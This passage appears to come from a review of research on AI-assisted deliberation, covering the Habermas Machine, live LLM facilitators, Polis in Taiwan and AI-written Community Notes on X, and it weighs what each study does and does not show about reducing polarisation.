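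A statement's position on a line indicates little about its content, though, because a statement that sets out both sides' reasons could sit at the same point as one that avoids the dispute.

The minority gained influence over the wording but lost some of its supporters. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

When members of a group move towards its majority view, the group can become more united without reducing division across society. Suppose one group of five residents favours closing the street by 3–2 and another opposes it by 3–2. If everyone adopts their group's majority view, group agreement rises from 20 to 100 in both. The ten residents are still split five against five, but neither group has a dissenter left. For issue polarisation to fall across the population, the groups have to move towards each other as well.

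### The virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues could look for this in a virtual citizens' assembly, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Group agreement rose, as it had in the earlier experiments, and on five of the nine questions opinion tended to shift in the same direction across the groups.

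| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. On asylum, a minority view became the majority view, so the groups did not simply follow whichever side was larger at the start. Opinion on Brexit did not move at all, which suggests the tool may not work on disputes that have become part of people's political identity.

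A shared direction is good news for agreement, but it would also appear if the AI had a slant. Four of the five shifts are towards positions more common on the left, with national pride the exception. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also moved further that way, and found no significant relationship. This is some reassurance, but the check compares groups with each other. If every group's statements framed asylum in the same favourable way, the groups would not differ and the check would find nothing. Nor did the assembly include groups without the AI, which would have shown how far opinion moves after ordinary discussion. (Deliberative polls shift average opinion too, so a shift is not a sign of bias in itself.)

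The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group believe the same false figure about asylum, their statement may well include it.

### Polite questions and feelings that nobody measured

The disputes in these experiments were milder than the thread about the high street. An LLM generated the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants also had nothing at stake, and they were writing to software that would turn whatever they wrote into calm prose. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is unknown whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome. Someone who expects the software to look for a compromise could exaggerate their opinion to pull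 the statement their way.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, points out in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that Tessler and colleagues did not measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed, so their results don't show whether affective polarisation fell. Participants might have come to respect their opponents, or the AI might just have found wording they could accept. In the experiments with persuasive chatbots, people's policy views could move closer together while their feelings stayed the same or grew colder, which is a reason not to assume that respect increased.

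Participants have little opportunity to warm to each other, because they never meet and the only text they get back is a joint statement with no names attached. In face-to-face talks, someone who hears that a shopkeeper might lose her business may come to like her even while still wanting the street closed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that their approach largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity of such talks. They argue that these may matter less when the purpose is to agree on a document, but that a compromise may fail in practice if the people who have to carry it out do not trust each other.

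### Putting the statement back into the discussion

An AI's draft can also be a starting point for people who do talk to each other. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested a method called Dynamic Deliberation on an online platform. After each round of discussion, the AI drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them. The AI then suggests what to focus on in the next round, to help participants refine or extend any emerging agreement. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views.

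That last finding is promising, because a tool that appealed only to moderates would do little to help a divided debate. But people can prefer a conversation without disliking their opponents any less, and the reported results do not include a measure of affective polarisation.

The focal points also give the AI an influence that the Habermas Machine doesn't have. Participants control the statements by voting, but the choice of focal points determines which disagreements get discussed. Suppose most residents vote for a statement that shops must be able to receive deliveries. The AI could make delivery hours the focus of the next round, and by the third round the group might have a detailed timetable. A resident who thinks the street should stay open all day can still vote against every statement, but the group would already be discussing how the closure will work.

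### Larger groups and absent participants

The strongest practical case for an AI mediator is for groups too large for a human to handle, since five people can mediate their own dispute. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, though they note that newer LLMs could take in a thousand opinions at once. Platforms such as Polis already gather opinions on that scale.

Minority views may fare worse in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had LLMs summarise opinions on American tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, using a sample of 1,000 responses. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's, and every model's summaries were less representative of those who thought it did. This does not contradict the weight of 0.36, because these summaries had no critique round in which a minority could object.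 It suggests that critiques are needed to represent minorities well, and satisfying a thousand critiques is much harder than satisfying five.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that maximising endorsement in a large and varied group might produce short, bland statements. They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make errors easier to find. But a view held by 100 of the thousand residents might have only one supporter at each table, and if the tables' statements omit it, it won't reach the later stages.

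Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *HABERMOLT* and removed the need for people to be present. On their public website, an AI agent interviews a user, keeps notes on their views and joins deliberations on their behalf. The agents write and rank the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Users can correct what their agent wrote, and a weekly email prompts them to check.

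The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means the same content, compared with 0.649 for the only 33 opinions written after the agent had interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the LLM's default view of a topic was replacing the user's. If so, agreement among agents can make users appear to share an opinion that came largely from the model.

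### Whether endorsement is the right target

Several critics think the Habermas Machine's goal is wrong, however well it works. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* observes that the machine's designers built it to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whom it includes.

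*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) gives the objection in most detail. In a real deliberation, people give reasons, others challenge them, and both may come to want something different. In the Habermas Machine, participants only write opinions and judge texts, so nobody has to answer anybody else. The software takes their preferences as given and searches for the words that best satisfy them. It must also produce an agreed text, so the group cannot conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that this misreads Habermas, for whom people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas also said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, and that he objected publicly to the use of his name. Google DeepMind replied that it did not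 intend to use his name for any future project.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer this kind of criticism in two ways. First, common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can record that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y, which gives the next discussion an agenda. Second, the statements are non-binding proposals that participants can criticise, change or reject.

The first answer shows that the software can record disagreement, but not that it will, because the simulated election rewards whichever statement members are likely to rank highest. One candidate statement might say that everyone wants a thriving street that balances the needs of all its users. Another might say that everyone wants deliveries to get through, but that residents disagree about whether a closure would ruin the shops. The second is far more useful to the council, but it wins only if residents prefer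 an accurate account of their disagreement to a pleasant but vague statement. They may well do so, since vaguer statements did not win more approval across groups in the Polis data. But this has to be tested for AI drafts, and approval ratings alone cannot test it.

The second answer is correct about formal power but understates influence. After two-thirds of rounds, participants said the group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. A non-binding statement can still change what people think, which is one reason to care how the software chooses it. A council that pays for such an exercise will also find it awkward to ignore the result.

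The charge that agreement replaces reasoning can be partly tested, because researchers can measure reasoning. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did so with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect on their views without pushing them in any direction. The groups then deliberated, and their discussions were scored on the Discourse Quality Index, which rates things such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Discussions scored 0.31 SD higher after the chatbot than after no reflection, and 0.27 SD higher than after reflection without AI. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. Participants also reported more empathy towards those who dissented. Because the AI helped people prepare and left the arguing to them,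 this approach avoids most of Palomo Hernández's objection, but it doesn't give the group a shared text.

Another option is to keep the drafting software and change what it maximises. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes scoring each candidate statement as follows:

**score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure**

Coverage is how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, and diversity is how well it reflects minority clusters. Erasure is how much the statement omits important criticisms. The Greek letters are weights. Suppose the pleasant sentence about a thriving street scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.6 for erasure, while the statement that names the dispute scores 0.7 and 0.1. The pleasant sentence ranks higher on endorsement alone. If erasure counts half as much as endorsement and the other terms are equal, the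 scores become 0.5 and 0.65, and the more informative statement ranks higher.

Zaghouani would also require every statement to include a line naming the remaining conflicts, let participants trace each clause to the opinions behind it, and give them a veto. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the weights before the discussion began, because a high weight on endorsement brings back the original problem. The proposal still needs to be tested. An experiment could give some groups statements chosen for endorsement and others statements chosen by the fuller score, then compare how much each kind helped the groups make a decision.

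## Experiments with AI facilitators in live group discussion

The Habermas Machine drafts statements for participants who never talk to each other, whereas a live AI facilitator joins the conversation and has to decide within seconds whether to speak. Asking a shopkeeper about deliveries may help when two drivers in the group are starting to calm down, but if the facilitator asked the same question after every message, people would just learn to ignore it.

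Researchers have tested LLMs as live facilitators in several randomised experiments. The LLMs usually got more facts or arguments into the discussion, and they sometimes improved the group's decision. Hardly any of the experiments measured whether participants ended up less divided or less hostile.

### When to speak, to whom and how

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project whose researchers include Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, has explicit rules for when and how its AI tools intervene. Its AI facilitator speaks only after a trigger, such as a dismissive remark, a one-sided claim or two people restating their views without answering each other. It then stays silent for at least eight messages. Its responses include acknowledging feelings, asking people to take the other's perspective and pointing out common ground. A separate AI assistant invites a participant to say more if they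 have written less than about half as much as their partner.

The limits exist because LLMs tend to interrupt too much. Tsirmpas and colleagues trained ten social scientists in facilitation tactics and showed them six-comment excerpts from real discussions. The experts judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or stay out. Most of them usually chose to stay out. Six open-source LLMs given the same guidelines recommended stepping in far more often, mainly to encourage people. The LLMs differed most sharply from the experts when participants were calmly telling stories and needed no help.

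The experts also disagreed with each other. For one excerpt that contained both polite hedging and growing aggression, half wanted to reward the politeness and half wanted to curb the aggression. So there is often no agreed answer for an LLM to learn.

Tsirmpas and colleagues also tested whether software could predict when real facilitators had intervened. One LLM predicted an intervention almost every time, and another missed nine out of ten interventions. A small classifier trained on records of past discussions was more consistent. It identified 56% of the real interventions, but only 40% of the interventions it predicted were real. The LLMs were fairly small by current standards, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the leading models may predict interventions better.

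Human and LLM facilitators also differ in what they say. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave both the same instructions in the same live task. The humans sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, while the LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent seven of about 79 words. The LLM addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans, and almost a quarter of the humans never singled anyone out. One likely reason is that people find it awkward to tell a stranger they have been quiet. Participants thought the LLM was better at drawing out and combining information, but also more distracting.

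The human facilitators were ordinary participants with a short set of instructions. A professional might write less than the LLM and still call on the quiet members.

### More facts, but not always better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues divided 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision-makers who had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. They used a hidden profile task, in which each person's information points to the wrong answer and only the combined information points to the right one. Overall, the fictional city of Eldoron had six more good facts than bad ones, while its rival Myloria had only two more. But each member saw only some of the facts, and every member's briefing favoured Myloria.

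Groups with the LLM facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator (0.61 SD). They also mentioned more facts than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the LLM, compared with 39% of the unfacilitated groups. But only 23% of the groups with the LLM chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unfacilitated groups, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

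The researchers' calculation helps to explain this. If every group had just added up the facts its members mentioned, 63% of the LLM's groups and 60% of the unfacilitated ones would have chosen Eldoron. The extra facts therefore barely changed how often the evidence favoured Eldoron, and many groups chose wrongly despite having enough evidence. They gave more weight to facts about Myloria, the city everyone had preferred at the start. People who have chosen a side before a political discussion may do the same.

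A more selective facilitator got better results. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three tried to pick the best of three job candidates. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how much it would help to sum up, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It scored each move from 0 to 100 and spoke only if the best one scored above 70. It was not told which candidate was best. The share of groups that decided correctly rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

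The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that better timing explains their different results. Córdova and colleagues had smaller groups, a newer model and a facilitator that could challenge early agreement. They also counted a decision as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation made groups much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may come from groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the third came to agree with them. Alsobay and colleagues counted majority decisions, so that kind of change would not have affected their results.

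Córdova and colleagues also had the facilitator write to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others. Both versions produced the same share of correct decisions. With the public facilitator, members revealed 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one person had known, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. The figure for private messages was 1.9, which was not significantly different from either. Participants rated the public facilitator as more usable.

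### Arguments that nobody has made

Hiring tasks have a right answer, and everyone in the group wants to find it. A group debating whether to close a street may instead lack an argument that nobody present would think of or want to make. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built ArgumentBot to supply such arguments. It compares the discussion with a list of arguments that the researchers drew from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it picks an argument that nobody has mentioned and asks whether the group has considered it.

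The researchers ran two experiments in Britain, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. In the first experiment, groups made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, they made 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator and 15.4 without it. The effect was weaker when the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, and in the second experiment that version had no significant effect on how many arguments each person made.

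These counts exclude the bot's messages but include participants' replies to them. Since the bot offered three new arguments in each discussion, the whole gain could come from people taking up its suggestions. That would still be useful in a one-sided discussion, but would be less impressive than prompting people to think of new arguments themselves.

#### Telling people that the facilitator is an AI

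In the second experiment, Vuk and colleagues told some groups that the moderator was an AI. These groups made 16.6 distinct arguments on average, compared with 17.4 for groups that saw only the label "Moderator", but the difference was not significant. Groups with the openly labelled AI moderator still did better than groups with no bot. Disclosing the AI therefore need not cancel its benefit, which matters where the law requires disclosure, though the experiment does not rule out that disclosure slightly reduces the benefit.

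The label matters more when people observe a heated conversation from outside. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* reports a survey experiment in which participants read heated conversations followed by a facilitator's message, labelled as written by either an AI or a human. The text was identical, but participants rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when it was labelled as an AI. Those who had already seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. People may judge a facilitator by its label when they have little else to go on, and by its messages once they are in the discussion. Neither experiment shows what happens when an openly labelled AI intervenes in a live political argument.

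An AI that argues against the majority may also make a lone dissenter feel less exposed. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an LLM that played devil's advocate in groups where some members had less power than others. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members felt only slightly safer speaking up, and the change was not significant.

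### Feeling included and being included

Whether people liked a facilitator is not a reliable measure of how well it worked. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it for five minutes and then split it again. Groups that ended in closer agreement had more influence over the real donations.

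In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, groups had no facilitator, an LLM summariser or an LLM troubleshooter. The troubleshooter looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member and tried to fix them. Neither LLM increased agreement significantly more than having no facilitator. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the troubleshooter. There was little room for improvement, because the average group started at about 88 and at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended at 100. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a facilitator could do for people who strongly disagree.

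#### How repetition moved the money

The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the troubleshooter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Nobody had told the LLMs to disfavour it, and they were instructed not to introduce their own ideas.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that repetition was responsible. When a facilitator restates one person's unusual proposal, everyone else can end up starting from that figure. For example, in one discussion in the smaller study, where the facilitators had only brief instructions, one member had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both splits and later asked whether everyone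 would accept 50-50-0. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, but the group settled on giving them nothing.

The researchers had not planned to analyse individual charities, so another experiment is needed to confirm the shift. If it holds up, it is a form of unintended steering that a measure of agreement cannot detect, because a group can agree just as closely on a different decision.

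#### What participants said and what the transcripts show

Participants preferred the facilitated discussions. Many said that the AI had made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts show that participation was no more equal than without a facilitator. Groups with a facilitator sent slightly fewer messages of their own, 14 per discussion compared with 15. In the smaller study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 539 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote 116. Participants still preferred it to Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote much less.

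Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but their survey suggests that the illusion was weaker than the name implies. Right after each discussion, participants rated how far they had felt heard and understood at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either LLM. They expressed a greater sense of inclusion only when explaining which discussion they had preferred. The researchers also report that participants trusted the facilitated process more, but the published questionnaire has no question about trust, so this finding is less well supported than the shift in donations.

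ArgumentBot had the opposite effect on people's impressions. In the second ArgumentBot experiment, participants felt they had less equal opportunities to contribute when the bot was present, and in most versions they found the discussion less representative. The balance of messages had not changed, however. Some participants may have felt the bot was using up their ten minutes. Its list of mainstream arguments may also have left people with unusual views feeling ignored.

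If a council chose its facilitator for the high street dispute by exit survey, it might pick one that residents enjoyed, even though two people did most of the talking and the AI's summaries may have skewed the plan. A shopkeeper who had barely spoken would then find it harder to complain, because the survey would show that everyone felt heard. The LLM can have the same bias towards pleasing users, since companies often train their models on what users prefer. To detect these problems, the council would need to measure how much each person spoke, track whose proposals survived and compare the outcome with that of groups without the AI.

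### Groups that disagree and groups that already agree

An AI can help people prepare for a discussion without interrupting it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Haiwen Li, Manon Revel and colleagues had participants spend seven minutes reflecting on their views with a chatbot, writing down their reflections alone, or watching an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Reflecting with the chatbot raised the quality of the discussion by 0.31 standard deviations.

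Using the chatbot beforehand improved discussions by 0.38 SD in groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy, but did not improve them in groups whose members all leaned the same way. The same LLM, Google's Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to ways of arguing that participants had picked up from it, although the researchers checked its scores against those of human raters and another model.

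Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported 0.15 SD more empathy with opponents than those who had reflected alone. After the discussion, they were no longer significantly more empathetic than those who had watched the video. Talking to real opponents may have given everyone much the same benefit.

Opinions followed a similar pattern. During the reflection stage, 30% of the chatbot's users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average person had moved by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, however they had prepared. The chatbot therefore seems to have led people to change their opinions sooner without increasing the overall change. Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which is some reassurance that the chatbot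 did not push people towards a position. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

Like-minded groups may need a facilitator that brings in disagreement. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators in discussions of Dutch climate policies. One summed up the discussion and looked for common ground. The other looked for a missing viewpoint and argued for it with evidence, using profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 people.

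With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The largest shift was in a group where three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. With the AI that voiced absent viewpoints, most groups became more moderate. These results fit the theory of group polarisation, because a summary of a one-sided discussion repeats one-sided arguments and shows everyone which view is dominant.

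With only 16 students, the study is far too small to settle the matter. Each student tried both facilitators, and there were no discussions without an AI for comparison. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The students said the absent viewpoints gave them new arguments and helped them understand other opinions, but did not increase their respect or empathy. If larger studies confirm this pattern, such a facilitator would reduce issue polarisation more than affective polarisation.

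### When discussion widens the spread of views

Not every facilitator should be judged by whether opinions move closer together. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large deliberative polls on technology policy, with 6,342 participants in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023. An automated moderator ran the small groups by managing a speaker queue and limiting each turn to 45 seconds. Control groups answered the same surveys without discussion.

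After the discussions, the spread of opinion had widened on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, compared with 3% and 2% in the control groups. This may not be polarisation, because a wider spread alone does not show whether the original camps have moved apart.

Suppose two drivers and two cyclists rate their support for closing the high street from 0 to 10. After a discussion, their ratings might change in either of these ways:

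| Resident | Before | If the camps harden | If views reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Cyclist 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Cyclist 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Gap between the camps' averages | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Both outcomes contain the ratings 1, 2, 8 and 9, so they have the same spread, which is wider than before. But in one, drivers and cyclists have moved further apart, and in the other, the division between them has disappeared.

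Goyal and colleagues tell such cases apart with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who was more supportive before the discussion is still more supportive afterwards:

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs**

Four residents form six pairs. If the camps harden, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If views reshuffle so that four pairs keep their order and two reverse, τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. In the real polls, τ was lower among people who had taken part in discussions than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Discussion therefore reshuffled opinions on nearly all the questions, whether or not it widened their spread.

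Careless answers would also lower τ, so a low value does not prove that people changed their minds for good reasons. The control groups show how much reshuffling comes from answering a survey twice, but participants also read briefing material and heard experts. The polls are therefore evidence about deliberation as a whole and cannot show what the automated moderator contributed.

Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning in a third poll, with 617 participants and transcripts linked to survey answers. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples. Whether an argument was new made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that ArgumentBot could add arguments to a discussion without much affecting what people think.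 A facilitator that asks a speaker for an example might have more influence.

### Outcomes that improve and outcomes that few studies measure

| Experiment | Facts or arguments | Participation | Decisions or opinions | Feelings towards opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | More facts | More members contributed a fact | No better | Not measured |
| Córdova and colleagues | More facts when messages were public | No more equal | More often correct | Not measured |
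| Vuk and colleagues | More arguments | No more equal | Not reported | Not measured |
| Parisi and colleagues | Not counted | No more equal | Same agreement, different donations | Not measured |
| Xia and colleagues, absent viewpoints | More new arguments, by participants' own account | Less domination by a few, by participants' own account | Most groups more moderate | No gain in respect or empathy |

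The most dependable benefit of an LLM facilitator is a wider range of facts and arguments. It can also get a silent member to speak, though this rarely makes the conversation more equal. The troubleshooter in the charity study tried to draw out quiet members 251 times, with no measurable effect on the balance of participation. People usually like having the facilitator but, as with ArgumentBot, they may also feel crowded out.

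There is almost no evidence on polarisation. Only the study with 16 students tested whether a live AI facilitator made groups more or less extreme, and none of the five used a feeling thermometer. The tasks partly explain this, because people do not divide into hostile camps over a fictional city or a job candidate. A second study for *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* comes closer to a real dispute. It pairs people who disagree, some of them about politics, and has an AI facilitate their live conversation, but it was still running when its researchers described it. Adding a feeling thermometer to such a study would take only a couple of survey questions, repeated a month later to see whether any change had lasted.

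## What happens on platforms that already use these tools

AI facilitators are mostly still research projects, but several other tools have run at full scale for years. X and Meta publish notes that raters with opposing views both find helpful, Taiwan has consulted citizens through Polis, and every large platform scans comments automatically. Observing these systems shows how much they produce and where they fail, but seldom whether they make people less divided, because there is no comparable public without the tool and platforms rarely ask users how they feel about the other side.

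### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

In a Polis consultation, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. They cannot reply to each other, so they have little opportunity to quarrel. The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these rows differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People close together on the map form a cluster. Nobody has to declare a side, so residents who vote alike on statements about the high street end up together whatever party they support.

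Polis then looks for statements that every cluster likes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the rule. For each cluster, the software adds 1 to the number of "agree" votes and 2 to the number of all votes, divides the first by the second, and multiplies the results across clusters. Suppose 80 residents form one cluster and 20 form another:

| Statement | Agree in large cluster | Agree in small cluster | Overall approval | Polis score |
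|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 79 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 81% | 80/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Let deliveries in before ten | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76% | 61/82 × 17/22 = 0.57 |

The closure is more popular overall, but the delivery rule scores far higher because neither cluster rejects it.

The best-known case is from 2015, when vTaiwan, a project that civic volunteers ran with the government, used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018, MIT Technology Review) describes how participants first split into camps for and against Uber, then began writing statements about shared concerns, such as passenger safety and insurance, to win votes from the other camp. Seven statements won almost universal approval, including calls for a fair regulatory regime and for the registration of private passenger vehicles.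 Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, took the statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along similar lines.

The Uber case shows that two camps can agree on a list of demands and that a government can use it. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because participants agreed on new statements without having to change their views on the old ones. Someone could vote for compulsory insurance and still want Uber gone. Participants had also chosen to take part, and the votes didn't measure whether they disliked the other camp any less. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed operators. It returned two months later by working with licensed car-rental companies.

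By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 national issues and reported that more than 80% had led to decisive government action, though the government would presumably have acted on some of them anyway. Horton reports that Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, complained that the government did not have to heed the results.

### How many Community Notes readers see

Most proposed Community Notes on X never reach the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed up. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024. The share is lowest in languages with few notes. *Community Notes*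 (2025) reports that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes, while languages with more than 1,000 notes averaged 10.9%.

Raters usually ignore these notes rather than reject them. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of a sample of about 30,000 notes on health never gathered enough votes for a verdict either way.

Some notes are wrong or attached to posts that need no correction, so a low display rate is not in itself a failure. A better test is how often notes appear on posts that professionals have already debunked. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% of them carried a note. Professionals and volunteers choose posts to check differently, but about four in five is still a large share of debunked posts to leave without a note.

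### Delay, resharing and partisan balance

Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a typical post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. For health posts, the median wait was 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for ratings to produce a verdict.

People share a post on X less once a Community Note appears on it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, cite two outside estimates in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.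 Neither team could assign notes at random, so both had to estimate how far the posts would have spread without notes.

The delay removes much of the benefit. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, a post has received about 87% of its eventual reposts after 18.1 hours. Cutting the remaining 13% by 46% removes only about 6% of the total. A post that takes off late would lose more, and one that spreads in the first hour would lose almost nothing.

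Both sides have complained about the balance of notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, found 2.3 times as many flagged posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Left-leaning raters could not have produced this gap alone, because a note needs approval from raters on both sides. Note writers could still have contributed by checking Republican posts more often, since raters can only approve notes that someone has written.

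The opposite worry is that each side can block corrections it dislikes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a partisan veto and argues that it suppresses accurate notes on very viral posts. The low publication rate for election notes is consistent with this argument. Both accounts can be true, since Republicans can receive more notes even if both parties avoid many that they deserve.

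These studies counted notes and reposts. A false story about the other party may do less damage if fewer people see it, but the studies did not measure whether readers' dislike of that party changed.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, and human raters still decide which ones appear. The largest system, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI itself. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

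1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note or questioned a claim.
2. A model predicts which of these posts could earn a published note, and the system drops most of the unlikely ones.
3. Two versions of Grok, the company's LLM, search for evidence and draft notes.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful.
5. After submission, another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly.

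In June 2026, this one system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using 22% of raters' votes. It wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes X published each day rose by 86%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write, because no person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a published one. But some of those posts would have received a human note anyway, since a volunteer who finds a decent note already in place has little reason to write another. The 86% rise is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate these posts from those that have a note only because of AI. On 30% of noted posts, only people had proposed notes, so AI hasn't made volunteers redundant.

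The supply of raters is now a tighter limit than the supply of notes. Arora and colleagues found that contributors and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

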